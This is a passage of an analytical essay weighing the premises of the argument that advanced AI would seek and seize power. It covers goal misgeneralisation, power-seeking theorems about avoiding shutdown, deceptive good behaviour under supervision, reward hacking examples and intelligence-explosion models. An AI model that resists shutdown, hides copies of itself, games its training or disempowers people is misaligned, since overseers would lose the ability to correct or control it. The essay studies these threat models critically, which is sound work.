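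He also pictures the goal as a separate component that could hold one content as easily as another. Belrose and Pope think an AI's "goal" is only a convenient summary of its behaviour, so an AI that behaves helpfully in all the situations it is likely to meet has the right goal in every sense that matters. Belrose later explained that this argument was a fallback, needed only if some form of the indifference principle survives. Their view of the mind is controversial, and it gives little reassurance about situations that developers didn't foresee.

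Another commenter, who accepts that superintelligence may kill us for other reasons, objects that the "many goals fit the training" argument would also rule out image recognition, speech synthesis and chatbots that follow instructions in languages their makers never used for instruction training, all of which exist. In one experiment, an AI trained on a video game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand edge of the level learned to go right instead of to collect the coin. Moving the coin in just a couple of per cent of the training games fixed the problem, but the experimenters had to know which two goals the AI might confuse.

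A reader of *Counting arguments in AI safety* defends the counting argument by saying that almost any method of choosing goals would rarely produce friendly ones, unless it had very specific information built into it. The author replies with an analogy from biology. Of all the DNA sequences that would produce a creature at least as intelligent as a mouse, only a tiny fraction would give it legs, yet animals with legs are common because natural selection favours them. Training may favour goals compatible with our survival in the same way, or it may not, and we can't find out which by counting the alternatives.

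Belrose and Pope go too far in the other direction when they put the chance of spontaneous scheming at perhaps 0.1% or less. One of their reasons is that networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change only slightly when their inputs change slightly, whereas a schemer has to switch suddenly from good behaviour to bad when it sees an opportunity. Networks do have this tendency, but they also learn to respond to subtle cues when doing so improves their performance in training, and the tendency can't support so precise a figure.

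### Evolution, upbringing and breeding

Yudkowsky and Soares argue for P2 from natural selection, the one process known to have produced general intelligence. The fourth chapter of their book is called "You Don't Get What You Train For" (If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, *Resources for Chapter 4*). Natural selection favoured whatever helped our ancestors leave descendants. It gave people a taste for sex, sugar and fat, which led to surviving children in the ancestral environment. Technology, including condoms, has since let people enjoy all three without having children.

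Yudkowsky and Soares expect the same of AI. They think training will give it drives that correlate with good performance at the time, but that these will diverge from what developers intended once the AI has more power and options. They conclude that a mature AI's preferences will be "practically impossible to predict" and "vanishingly unlikely" to match ours, no matter how developers train it.

If we can't predict an AI's preferences, they might turn out well. To conclude that they are likely to be bad, the evolutionary argument needs the further premise that most possible preferences are bad. It therefore depends on the counting argument and shares its difficulties.

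Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, dispute the analogy between evolution and AI training. They run Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work with AI, and they note that their critics think this will destroy the world. They point out that evolution can change only the genome, which holds far less information than a brain and none of what an animal learns during its life. Genes set up a learning process, and that process shapes most of the animal's particular motives. Gradient descent adjusts every weight in the network that produces the behaviour, so developers have much finer control.

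Barnett and colleagues think training is more like learning within a lifetime. A person who grows up in a culture where everyone thinks lending money at interest is immoral will very probably think so too. They argue that with this kind of learning, you do get what you train for.

They are right about how gradient descent works, and this seriously weakens the evolutionary analogy. But upbringing is a less reassuring model than they suggest. Medieval merchants were brought up to believe that lending at interest was a sin, and many charged it anyway, disguised as a fee for exchanging currency. Children are also born with dispositions, such as wanting other people's approval, that make them receptive to their culture's values. An AI might not have these, although it does learn from an enormous amount of human writing.

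Gradient descent also adjusts a network based only on its behaviour in training. If two motives produce the same behaviour there, as with going right and collecting the coin, gradient descent can't directly favour the one the developers want. Developers can therefore have fine control over the weights without knowing which weights would produce that motive.

*Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* proposes a comparison that falls between evolution and upbringing. Boudry and Friederich make a similar comparison, with dog breeding, in arguing against Hendrycks. Natural selection couldn't prepare people for condoms before they existed, but developers can test an AI in new situations and retrain it if they dislike the result. This works as long as developers can recognise a bad result and the AI doesn't prevent the retraining.

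None of these analogies gives P2 a probability. Evolution shows that a powerful selection process can produce motives very different from what it selects for, while upbringing and dog breeding show that values and temperaments can often be passed on fairly well. A defender of P2 would need to show that training advanced AI will be more like evolution than like upbringing or breeding in the respects that matter.

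### How much misalignment is enough?

Few people expect training to give an AI exactly the intended goals, so it matters a great deal how large an error we can tolerate. Grace observes that people's values also differ, so "human values" covers a range. If an AI with values in that range decided the future, the result would be no worse, on average, than if other people decided it.

Yudkowsky has argued that value is fragile. If an AI had all our values except a dislike of boredom, its ideal future might be one perfect moment repeated forever. Grace replies that human faces are fragile in the same sense, since a face without a nose looks nothing like a normal one. But AI that learns from photographs doesn't forget the nose, as someone drawing from memory might. It makes small errors, which may be harmless.

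This comparison covers producing a typical face but not searching for whatever scores highest on a learned standard, which often turns up flaws in the standard. Belrose and Pope describe an imaginary hospital system that generates many plans for an operation and picks the one least likely to lead to a malpractice suit. Given enough plans to choose from, it might tell the staff to keep cleaning the operating theatre and never operate. Belrose and Pope find this reassuring because the plan is useless rather than a bid for power, but it still shows how a small error in the standard can lead to a large one in the outcome.

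Thorstad, whose example of a system that slightly overvalues green tea shows how harmless misalignment can be, describes two ways in which it could be serious enough for the power-seeking argument:

- "Catastrophic underweighting": the agent gives some types of human disempowerment much less negative value than it should.
- "Rapid swamping": the agent values some goal so highly that an achievable amount of it would outweigh the harm of disempowering us.

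Let *D* be the harm an agent sees in disempowering humanity, and *V*(*q*) the value it places on the extra amount *q* of something that it could get by taking control. Other things being equal, the agent favours taking control if *V*(*q*) > *D*. Underweighting makes *D* too small, and swamping makes *V*(*q*) too large.

Even a preference for people drinking green tea could lead to swamping. Suppose an AI sets *D* at a billion units and values each extra cup at a thousandth of a unit. If it took control and made eight billion people drink three more cups a day, it would gain 24 million units a day, and the tea would outweigh our disempowerment after 42 days. But if it valued each additional cup less and less, so that tea could never be worth more than a million units in total, no amount of tea could outweigh our disempowerment.

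To establish rapid swamping, one would have to show that an AI has a misplaced value, that the value keeps adding up without levelling off, and that the AI could get far more of it by ruling people than by working with them. One would also have to show that the AI would weigh our disempowerment against the benefits. Many people wouldn't commit murder for any sum of money, and an AI with a similar prohibition on disempowering us would not do the calculation at all.

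Anyone arguing for catastrophic underweighting has to explain how an AI could end up caring so little about human control when its developers want the opposite. Thorstad considers two mechanisms. In reward mis-specification, developers reward something that only roughly matches what they want. One AI, rewarded for having few visibly dry tomato plants, put a bucket over its head so that it couldn't see them. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagines a far worse case, in which somebody asks a superintelligence to cure cancer as fast as possible and it gives everyone tumours to speed up the trials. In goal misgeneralisation, an AI learns a goal that works in training but fails elsewhere. One AI learned to open chests with keys, but in an environment with plenty of keys it kept collecting them and ignored the chests.

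Thorstad accepts that such errors occur and may escape detection, but he argues that none of the known examples of misgeneralisation is remotely severe enough, and that many depend on very simple systems. He thinks a superintelligence would not take its instructions so literally. When he put Russell's case to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that was already far from the best, it refused to give anyone tumours and explained that the aim was to save lives.

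Thorstad's reply works well against the fear that a superintelligence would misunderstand us, but less well against the fear that it would understand us and not care, which the orthogonality thesis leaves open. GPT-4o's answer is stronger evidence of what it knows about morality than of what it would do with real power. To support underweighting, a defender of P2 would need evidence that AI can learn what people value without coming to value it, and that this gap persists despite developers' efforts to close it. The gap would also have to concern human control in particular, since an AI could have unusual preferences about many other things and still leave us in charge.

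One advantage of P2 is that it requires only some agents to be seriously misaligned. If developers build 100 systems and each independently has a 1% chance of serious misalignment, the chance that at least one has it is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. But real systems aren't independent, because companies use similar methods and data, so the systems might all turn out well or all have the same flaw. If only one system in a hundred were misaligned, the other 99 might be the tame AI that Boudry expects to have on our side, which would make P4 harder to defend.

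## Would most goals give an AI reason to take control?

An AI whose goals conflicted with ours might still leave us in charge, so the power-seeking argument also needs P3, the claim that such goals give an agent reason to take control. Defenders of P3 think almost any goal would give an agent that reason. Researchers have come closer to proving P3 than any other premise in the two arguments.

### Why power is useful for almost anything

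Omohundro's reasoning about the chess robot applies to most other goals too. Stuart Russell points out, for example, that a robot can't fetch coffee if it's dead. Omohundro calls tendencies such as self-protection and goal protection "drives", meaning that they "will be present unless explicitly counteracted". So he is predicting what happens by default, which designers may be able to prevent.

Bostrom's definition of instrumental convergence includes the prediction that many intelligent agents will probably pursue certain things because those things are useful for so many final goals. Survival, money, information and computing power all seem to qualify, and all are forms of power in a broad sense.

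People sometimes object that humans want power because evolution favoured ancestors who sought it, and that AI has no such ancestors. Carlsmith answers that the argument rests on power being useful for most objectives, wherever they came from, rather than on human behaviour. He is more sympathetic to another version of the objection. Nobody was trying to stop humans from seeking power as they evolved, whereas developers can try to stop AI from seeking it, and this may not be very hard.

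Goal protection is the most disputed of the drives. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* argues that rationality doesn't require it, because an agent that abandons a goal doesn't, by doing so, fail to pursue any goal it still has. This seems right about an agent that drops a goal of its own accord. But if the chess robot learns that its makers plan to retrain it to play draughts, it can foresee that it will win fewer games of chess and act on this while it still cares about chess.

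### From useful to catastrophic

Bostrom's definition moves from what would help an agent to what the agent will do. Thorstad separates these and adds a stronger claim, which a prediction of takeover needs:

- Goal realisation: some things, such as power, would make a wide range of goals more likely to succeed.
- Goal pursuit: a wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue these things.
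- Catastrophic goal pursuit: they would probably pursue them to a degree that, if they succeeded, would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

Thorstad's refusal to rob a bank shows that goal realisation can be true of someone without goal pursuit. His attitude to his salary shows that goal pursuit can be true of someone who doesn't want to take control. He pursues money, since he very much hopes to be paid each month, but he has no wish to rule the world. He points out that most people find world domination unappealing as well as unachievable.

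P3 is only slightly stronger than goal realisation, but getting from P3 to P4 requires another premise, which is roughly catastrophic goal pursuit. Arguments that power is useful can be correct without supporting that premise.

Even the idea of realising a goal needs some defence. Sharadin argues in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that Bostrom needs an account of what it is to "promote" a goal, and that the leading accounts, based on probability and on fit, don't support the dangerous version of his thesis. A mathematical version of the argument has to settle such questions by choosing definitions.

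### Turner's theorem

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) gives the best-known mathematical version of this argument. The paper uses a Markov decision process, a model in which an agent moves between a finite number of states. In each state the agent chooses an action, and the state and action determine the probability of each next state. The agent receives a reward *R*(*s*) for each state *s* it visits. A discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much future rewards count. If γ is ½, a reward on the next turn counts half as much as one now.

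An optimal policy is a rule for choosing actions that makes the discounted total of rewards as large as possible. Let *V\**(*s*, γ) be that total for an agent that starts in state *s*. Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals, and measure it by

POWER(*s*, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[*V\**(*s*, γ) − *R*(*s*)]

where E is the average over the reward functions the agent might have. They subtract *R*(*s*) because the agent has no influence over where it starts. The fraction in front converts the total into an average per turn, which stops it growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

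Suppose each state's reward is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1. An agent stuck in one state forever has a power of 1/2, since that is the average reward. If it can choose between two states and stay in the better one, its power is 2/3, because the larger of two such numbers averages 2/3. With *n* states to choose from, its power is *n*/(*n* + 1).

An agent won't necessarily choose the option that gives it more power. *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, Turner's informal account of the theorem, gives a simple example. An agent can eat candy, or it can wait and then choose between eating chocolate and hugging a friend. Each of the three outcomes lasts forever, so if the agent cares enough about the future, it should head for the one with the highest reward. Suppose the rewards are 3, 2 and 1 in some order. Candy gets the 3 in two of the six possible orders,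 and waiting is best in the other four.

The same is true of any three different rewards. The general proof relies on permutations, which reassign the same rewards to different states. Suppose a larger set of options in one part of the environment includes a copy of a smaller set in another, meaning that the copy matches the smaller set once we relabel the states. Whenever the smaller set is better, swapping the rewards of the matching states makes the larger set better. At least half of the permutations that favour either set must therefore favour the larger one. Turner and colleagues don't need to assume anything about how likely different rewards are, because the result holds for the permutations of every reward function.

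The result matters for AI because models usually represent shutdown as a single state that the agent can never leave. If the agent could otherwise end up in any of thousands of states, very few permutations give shutdown the highest reward. In Pac-Man, the game ends when a ghost catches the player, so most reward functions favour avoiding the ghosts, even though few of those functions resemble the game's scoring system.

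Turner and colleagues prove this only for optimal agents that can observe everything in a finite world. Even there, keeping more options open isn't always optimal. *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs* describes a small environment where about 91% of agents do best by taking the path with no further choices, given one discount rate and a particular distribution of rewards. Turner and colleagues also only conjecture that optimal agents would tend to accumulate resources at others' expense, and they acknowledge that they don't yet understand formally when an agent that seeks power would disempower anyone else.

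### Agents that have been through training

Real AI systems are rarely optimal, but Turner and Tadepalli (2022) show in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* that the tendency to seek power doesn't depend on optimality. It is enough for the decision-making process to be "retargetable", meaning that changing a setting, such as the goal, redirects what the agent does. A wide range of decision-making methods meet this condition, including some that involve learning. Turner and Tadepalli warn that retargetable training methods may eventually produce AI that seeks power over humans.

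Developers don't pick goals at random, though. They train AI to behave as they wish. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, argue that this training might not remove the goals that favour resisting shutdown. They consider every goal for which the agent's behaviour in training would have been optimal, and call this the training-compatible goal set. For the AI that learned to go right in a game where the coin was always on the right, the set includes both reaching the coin and reaching the end of the level.

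They then put the agent in a new situation where it can shut down or carry on, and reason as follows:

- In their model, an agent that shuts down collects the reward for shutdown once, but there are *n* other states to which it can keep returning.
- If it cares enough about the future and still prefers to shut down, the reward for shutdown must be higher than the reward for any of those *n* states.
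- Swapping the reward for shutdown with the reward for any one of them produces a goal that favours carrying on.
- None of these states occurred in training, so the new goal fits the training record just as well as the old one.

If there are *n* states the agent can keep returning to, every goal that favours shutdown has *n* counterparts that favour avoiding it, so at least *n*/(*n* + 1) of the compatible goals favour avoiding it. With nine such states, that is at least 90%.

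Krakovna and Kramar simplify by assuming that the agent learns a goal, cares a great deal about the future, and can't get back from the new situation to any state it met in training. They also assume that there are finitely many states and actions and that no rewards are negative. If rewards could be negative, an agent might choose to shut down because all its other options had negative rewards.

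Krakovna and Kramar also assume that training picks a goal at random from the compatible set, which again relies on the principle of indifference. The network that learned to add didn't produce a random selection of the answers its training data allowed, and an AI's attitude to shutdown might carry over to new situations in the same way. Krakovna and Kramar show that good behaviour in training can't guarantee that an AI will accept shutdown later, but their 90% is a proportion of possible goals, not the probability that a real AI will resist.

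### Avoiding shutdown without seizing power

Thorstad accuses Turner and colleagues of "premise shifting" because they prove a result about avoiding shutdown, while the power-seeking argument depends on a claim about catastrophic goal pursuit. If an AI were already trying to disempower humanity, its resistance to shutdown would help explain why we couldn't stop it, but not why it had started trying.

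One answer is that avoiding shutdown might itself require taking control. An AI can't be sure of surviving while people can switch it off, so one that badly wanted to survive might try to take away that ability. Thorstad agrees that the argument would work if agents believed they had to disempower humanity completely to prevent shutdown. But an AI could also protect itself by being useful or by hiding a copy on a distant computer, and either would be less dangerous for it than a war with humanity.

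According to Thorstad, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow argues that disempowering humans could leave an AI with fewer options, because it would have fewer agents to interact with. Gallow also distinguishes keeping an option from making it as secure as possible. Someone who saves money for emergencies has more options than someone who spends everything, but doesn't have to build a vault to protect the savings.

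Despite this objection, P3 holds in some situations. If people are about to shut an AI down, and it has no safer way to prevent this, nearly any long-term goal gives it some reason to take away their power to do so. A general prediction would require showing that capable AI systems will often be in that situation.

### Counting sheep

Thorstad also objects that the theorem's result depends on how many states we use to describe shutdown. He imagines replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states in which the AI does something like counting sheep. The AI can move freely around Dreamland but can never leave.

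Suppose there are nine states in which the AI keeps running and one in which it is shut down. If all the rewards are different and the AI cares only about where it ends up, it prefers to keep running under 90% of the permutations of those rewards. If we replace shutdown with 91 Dreamland states, each with a different number of sheep from 1 to 91, the AI prefers Dreamland under 91% of permutations. The theorem then implies that most agents would choose to go to Dreamland, even though the AI is as harmless there as if it were shut down.

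Thorstad thinks this creates a dilemma. If the prediction is right, developers can easily remove the threat by telling AI about Dreamland. The prediction may instead be wrong because a sophisticated agent would see that counting 40 sheep is much the same as counting 41. But then agents don't value every state separately, and we can infer little about whether they would avoid shutdown from the fact that it is only one state.

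Defenders should accept that the prediction is wrong. An AI that wants to make paperclips, cure cancer or win chess games would have no preference among the states of Dreamland, because none contains any paperclips, cures or games. States of the world outside contain different amounts of all three. For goals like these, staying out of Dreamland is still useful, and adding more sheep doesn't change that.

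I think this answer is good in substance, but it changes the argument. The defender now relies on the claim that AI's goals will concern the outside world and won't be satisfied by anything in Dreamland. That is plausible for AI that companies build to get things done, but it is an empirical claim about those companies and their training methods, and the theorem was supposed to make such claims unnecessary.

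### What permutations leave out

Thorstad's remaining objection, which he calls "motivational inertness", is the most important. An agent acts on the values it has, and the permutations of those values play no part in its thinking. They matter only if the agent could easily have had one of them instead.

Thorstad gives the example of meeting an old lady who wants to cross the street. He values helping her at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers produces someone who would rather rob her, but it isn't just luck that he is not that person. Adding blackmail and murder to the list of things he might do increases the number of permutations that favour a crime, but doesn't make him any more likely to commit one. He thinks the same is true of a superintelligence with a reasonable ability to learn values and reasonable training.

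Turner and colleagues anticipated some of this. They note that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, which makes some permutations more likely than others, but add that it may be hard to find a reward function that doesn't reward harmful power-seeking. Krakovna and Kramar's result seems to help because it takes training into account, but it also assumes a random choice among the goals that remain, which Thorstad disputes.

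A more promising reply is that training would favour the dangerous goals. According to *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022), an AI with ambitious misaligned goals would behave well while it expected its supervisors to penalise bad behaviour. It would therefore earn high rewards, and training would reinforce the goals that led it to seek them. If so, training might strengthen a desire for power. This reply doesn't depend on counting, but it assumes that the AI already has such goals and understands that it is being supervised, which would have to be tested by experiment.

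### Turner's change of mind

Turner once drew a much stronger conclusion from his work. In his doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), he predicted that most possible formal objectives would give a highly intelligent AI an incentive to take over the world. He estimated about a 70% chance that unaligned AI would wipe out humanity within fifty years.

In May 2023, Alex Turner added a note to his post *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, calling it "beautiful, correct in its narrow technical claims, and practically irrelevant to alignment". His main complaint was that it gave an unrealistic picture of what reward does. Its theorem treats the reward function as what the agent wants. In real training, reward determines how the training process adjusts the network, and the network needn't end up wanting reward or whatever the reward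 was for. For example, one AI that was rewarded for collecting coins learned to go right instead.

Turner didn't withdraw the mathematics, which still applies to any agent that maximises some quantity of its own. His note therefore counts against using the theorem to predict what a given reward function will produce. It counts less against P3, which is about agents that already have goals, however they got them.

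### Power as a wider range of possibilities

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, tries to defend what is right about instrumental convergence without relying on rewards. He represents an agent's situation as a tree of choices and chance events that ends in one of several outcomes. Each strategy gives the agent a "lottery", a probability for every outcome. An agent has more power if it can choose from a wider range of lotteries.

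He then asks what a "random agent" would do. This agent maximises expected utility, but we know almost nothing about what it wants. No outcome is more likely than another to have a given utility, no pattern of utilities is impossible, and the agent almost certainly cares about something. If two options are equally good, it chooses between them at random.

On the simplest definition, which Tarsney calls inclusion, one option gives more power than another if it offers every lottery the other does and at least one more. His Proposition 1 is that a random agent is more likely than not to take the option with more power, but isn't certain to.

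Suppose one path fixes outcome A, and another leaves the agent free to choose A, B or C. If the agent has random strict preferences, each outcome has a 1/3 chance of being its favourite. With probability 2/3 its favourite is B or C, and it strictly prefers the second path. Otherwise its favourite is A, which it can get either way, so it tosses a coin. The chance that it takes the second path is

2/3 + (1/3 × 1/2) = 5/6

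With 100 outcomes instead of three, the chance of a strict preference rises to 99%, and the chance of taking the second path rises to 99.5%.

Tarsney gets a stronger result from a stricter definition of power, called interiority. Under this definition, an option gives an agent more power if it extends the range of available lotteries (probability distributions over outcomes) in every direction. Suppose an agent can give any one of three outcomes a probability of 50%, with the other two equally likely, and more computing power would let it raise the 50% to 60%. The agent is better off with the computing power whichever outcome it likes best. By Proposition 2, a random agent takes such an option with probability 1.

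Proposition 2 doesn't rely on counting, so it avoids both the Dreamland objection and motivational inertness. Every agent of this kind that cares which outcome occurs would choose the extra power, including one devoted to human welfare. This also makes the result less alarming, because we can't infer whether an AI's goals are bad from its willingness to accept power of this kind.

Tarsney quotes Gallow's complaint that some definitions make it trivial that power is useful. If "power" means being able to pursue your ends without giving anything up, of course you would want it. Tarsney replies that his results also imply that agents may give things up or take risks to get power. Under interiority, any agent that cares about the outcome will accept a small enough risk to get it.

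### Taking control closes off some futures

But real choices almost never satisfy either definition, because gaining one option usually means losing another. For example, let A be a future in which people stay in charge throughout, and let B and C be futures that an AI could bring about by taking over. An AI that takes over can choose B or C, but it can no longer choose A. Even if it handed power back later, people would not have stayed in charge throughout.

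If the AI's preferences are random, it prefers B or C to A with probability 2/3. But developers will try hard to make AI prefer A, so we have no reason to treat its preference as random. Tarsney considers whether an agent might dislike seeking power for its own sake, and suggests that if we don't know its preferences, it is no more likely to dislike power than to like it. That is reasonable for an agent we know nothing about, but we will know something about an AI that people have trained.

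Tarsney has a definition of power that can compare A with a choice between B and C. It lets us relabel the outcomes, as Turner's theorem does, before checking whether one range of lotteries includes the other. But the result is weaker, because a random agent is at least as likely to choose more power in this sense as less, but may be no more likely (Proposition 3).

Suppose one path leads to outcomes A, B and C with probabilities (1/2, 1/3, 1/6), and a second path lets the agent choose between (1/3, 1/2, 1/6) and (1/6, 2/3, 1/6). Swapping the labels A and B on the first path gives the second path's first option, so the second path offers an equivalent of the first plus one extra option. But C has the same probability throughout, so an agent that prefers A to B will take the first path, and one that prefers B to A will take the second. An agent with random preferences is equally likely to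 take either path, and the extra option doesn't change those odds.

### Options that power cannot rank

One might hope for a better definition that could rank any two options and predict which one a random agent would probably choose. Tarsney proves that there isn't one. With three outcomes, his proof compares these options:

- Remove any one outcome, and leave the other two with a probability of 1/2 each.
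- Raise the probability of any one outcome to 3/5, and leave the other two with 1/5 each.

An agent that is easy to please might value two of the outcomes at 1 and the third at 0. Removing the bad outcome gives it an expected utility of 1, and making a good one more likely gives it 4/5. An agent that is hard to please might value one outcome at 1 and the others at 0. Removing a bad outcome gives it 1/2, and making the good one more likely gives it 3/5.

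The option most agents prefer therefore depends on whether most of them are easy or hard to please. Neither Tarsney's assumptions about random agents nor general principles about intelligence settle this, so a forecaster has to learn something about how developers produce the goals of actual AI systems.

### What an attempt might cost

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow also imagines an agent with randomly selected desires, and agrees that instrumental rationality would bias its choices. He finds some bias towards preserving its desires, as Bostrom expected, but also a bias towards choices that leave less up to chance.

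Suppose an agent can have A for certain, B for certain, or a coin toss between C and D, and the utility of each outcome is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1. The coin toss is worth the average of two utilities, which is less likely to be very high or very low than a single utility. It is therefore the best option about 29% of the time, compared with about 35% for each certain outcome.

Seeking power often means giving up something predictable for a wider but less certain range of possibilities. Gallow explained in an online discussion that this produces two opposing biases. An agent is somewhat more likely to choose a step that opens up further choices, because more of its possible plans begin that way, but somewhat less likely to choose one that leaves more to chance. He said he had no idea which bias would be stronger in a particular case.

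Suppose the agent in the three-outcome example has outcome A and can try to win a free choice of A, B or C. The attempt succeeds with probability *k*. If it fails, the agent gets the lowest possible utility, 0. With the same random utilities as before, the chance that the attempt is worth making is 2*k*/3. That is 2/3 if success is certain, 1/3 if the attempt works half the time, and about 7% if it works one time in ten.

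Adding more outcomes makes little difference. With *n* outcomes, the chance that an agent would attempt a takeover is *k*(*n* − 1)/*n*, where *k* is the takeover's chance of success. This is always below *k*. Even with a million outcomes, fewer than one agent in ten would attempt a takeover that had a 10% chance of success.

But this depends heavily on how the agents' utilities are distributed. Suppose there are 100 outcomes, and each agent values one of them at 1 and the rest at almost 0. Then 99% of agents have almost nothing to lose, and nearly all of those would try to take control at almost any odds. If each agent instead values 99 outcomes at 1 and only one at 0, then 99% already have what they want and wouldn't risk it. So a lot depends on whether AI systems will be able to get most of what they want while people are in charge. The rapid swamping that Thorstad describes would make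 an AI harder to satisfy than one whose goals level off.

### When near-absolute power is within reach

Tarsney thinks instrumental convergence becomes much more useful for prediction if an AI has a good chance of gaining absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No position could be better for an agent that maximises expected utility, whatever it wants. Absolute power is probably impossible, but a position that comes close would be nearly as attractive. The main exceptions would be agents that expect to do very well without such power, or to lose a great deal in getting it.

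The prediction that most goals would give an AI reason to take control is much weaker if future AI systems have to live among many others of similar strength, as even the most powerful people do today. No system could hope for anything like absolute power. Seeking power would also be risky and would mean giving up other things, as a person might give up a quiet, carefree private life, to use Tarsney's example.

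Even absolute power doesn't have to mean taking power from anyone else. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza, each willing to accept any toppings another suggests, so each has absolute power over the pizza. They would have to compete for that power only if they wanted different toppings and refused to give way. Similarly, an AI would have reason to disempower people only if they stood in the way of its goals, so P3 depends on the conflict that P2 describes.

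P3 also depends on P4. An AI that is almost certain to succeed risks little by trying, so a very wide range of conflicting goals would favour taking control. An AI that would probably fail has good reason not to try, unless it has little to lose. Anything that makes a takeover less likely to succeed should therefore also make some AI systems less likely to attempt one.

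## Could people keep control of systems more capable than themselves?

P4, the claim that AI systems which try to take control will succeed, can look true by definition. *AI as the slightly unbeatable opponent* defines intelligence as the ability to choose what happens in spite of opposition. By that definition, anyone who builds a machine more intelligent than all of humanity has already given up control, and "there are no extra argument steps necessary".

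If a machine counts as more intelligent than us only when it can beat us, P4 is true by definition. But P1 becomes much harder to defend, because a machine that outperformed every scientist and engineer at their work might still not count as more intelligent.

The essay also argues that an AI needs to be only slightly but consistently better than people. Small advantages do add up. An AI with a 51% chance of winning each independent contest against people would have about a 74% chance of winning most of 1,001 contests and about a 98% chance of winning most of 10,001. But people who saw that they were losing could change the rules, refuse to play or get help from other AIs. They would have less opportunity to do this if the AI's advantage was very large or grew very quickly.

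### Good's intelligence explosion

*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) makes the classic argument for a large and sudden advantage. Good defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design better machines than people can, and those could design better ones still. Good thought it more likely than not that somebody would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century (organism.earth, *All quotes from Irving John Good's*), and he believed that humanity's survival depended on building one early. But he attached the condition that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control" (quoted in Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, passage on Bookmate).

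Good's mechanism could still be right even though his date was wrong. But each machine may improve on the last without the series becoming much more capable than its original designers. If the first machine scores 10 points more than its designers on some test, the second scores 5 points more than the first, and each later gain is half the one before, no machine will score 20 points more than the original designers.

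Whether the improvements shrink like this depends on how quickly research gets harder. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, use a standard economic model of research:

d*A*/d*t* = *A*^(1−β) × *E*^λ

Here *A* is the quality of AI software and *E* is the amount of research effort. A higher λ means extra effort speeds up progress more, and a higher β means the difficulty of finding new ideas rises faster. If AI does all the research, better software provides more or better researchers, so *E* grows in proportion to *A*. The growth rate of *A* is then proportional to *A*^(λ−β). Progress speeds up if λ is greater than β, that is, if *r* = λ/β is greater than 1.

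Chan and colleagues, who include Bengio, Hinton and OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki, cite central estimates of *r* between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. Averaging across the areas gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so each doubling of software quality takes about 76% as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, nine take about 17 months, and progress is then more than ten times as fast as at the start.

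That calculation begins only once AI does all the research, and it assumes nothing else limits progress. The estimates are also very uncertain. In two of the three areas, the 90% interval for *r* includes values below 1, at which progress would slow down.

### Why an explosion might fizzle out

Thorstad (2024) argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that sustained growth of this kind is an extraordinary claim without enough evidence to support it. He compares research to fishing in a pond, where people catch the easiest fish first. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research (adjusted for inflation) produced over 40 drugs approved in the United States, but by the 2000s it produced less than one. He also warns against assuming that rapid growth will last. A famous model from 1960 implied that the world's population, now a little over eight billion, would become infinite by 2026.

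The philosopher David Chalmers argues that a small increase in intelligence can bring a large increase in the ability to design intelligent machines. He points out that the fairly small difference between Turing and an average person was the difference between inventing the computer and inventing nothing important. Thorstad replies that this is a single example from the very beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. He adds that many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing, yet they didn't design computers.

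These are good replies to Chalmers, but an explosion can still happen if the supply of AI researchers grows fast enough to compensate for ideas getting harder to find. The model above accounts for that difficulty through β.

Thorstad's point about bottlenecks is harder to answer. If engineers made nine-tenths of a process instantaneous but couldn't speed up the rest, the whole process would be only ten times as fast. In AI research, the slow part might be experiments, which need computing power as well as ideas. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) shows that an explosion requires research labour to be a good substitute for computing power. Nobody yet knows whether useful experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. Chan and colleagues report that if they do, better software alone could not cause an explosion, based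 on the limited data available.

Thorstad also argues that exponential increases in computing power have brought only linear improvements in measures such as chess ratings and weather forecasts. Ord (2026) points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that chess ratings are logarithmic, so a linear rise in rating is an exponential rise in the odds of winning. The same progress can therefore look gradual or explosive, depending on which reasonable scale is used.

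Ord's own doubts concern how long each cycle of improvement takes. He describes an old model by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, in which AI takes over the work of making computers faster. Each time computers double in speed, the AI researchers do too, so the next doubling takes half as long. If the first doubling takes two years, the second takes one year and the third takes six months, and infinitely many doublings would occur within four years.

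If no cycle can take less than three months, perhaps because training a new system takes that long, there are five doublings in the first four years. Computers are then 32 times as fast instead of infinitely fast, and their speed increases 16-fold every year after that. Ord thinks such a minimum is very likely, and that progress would eventually level off. But 16-fold growth every year would still be very hard to keep up with.

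P4 doesn't require an intelligence explosion. Thorstad argues against people who expect machines to surpass the cleverest human by as much as that human surpasses a mouse. An AI might be capable of taking control long before that point, and it might develop that capability gradually. If Thorstad is right, people will have more time to prepare, but they could still lose control.

### Winning by numbers

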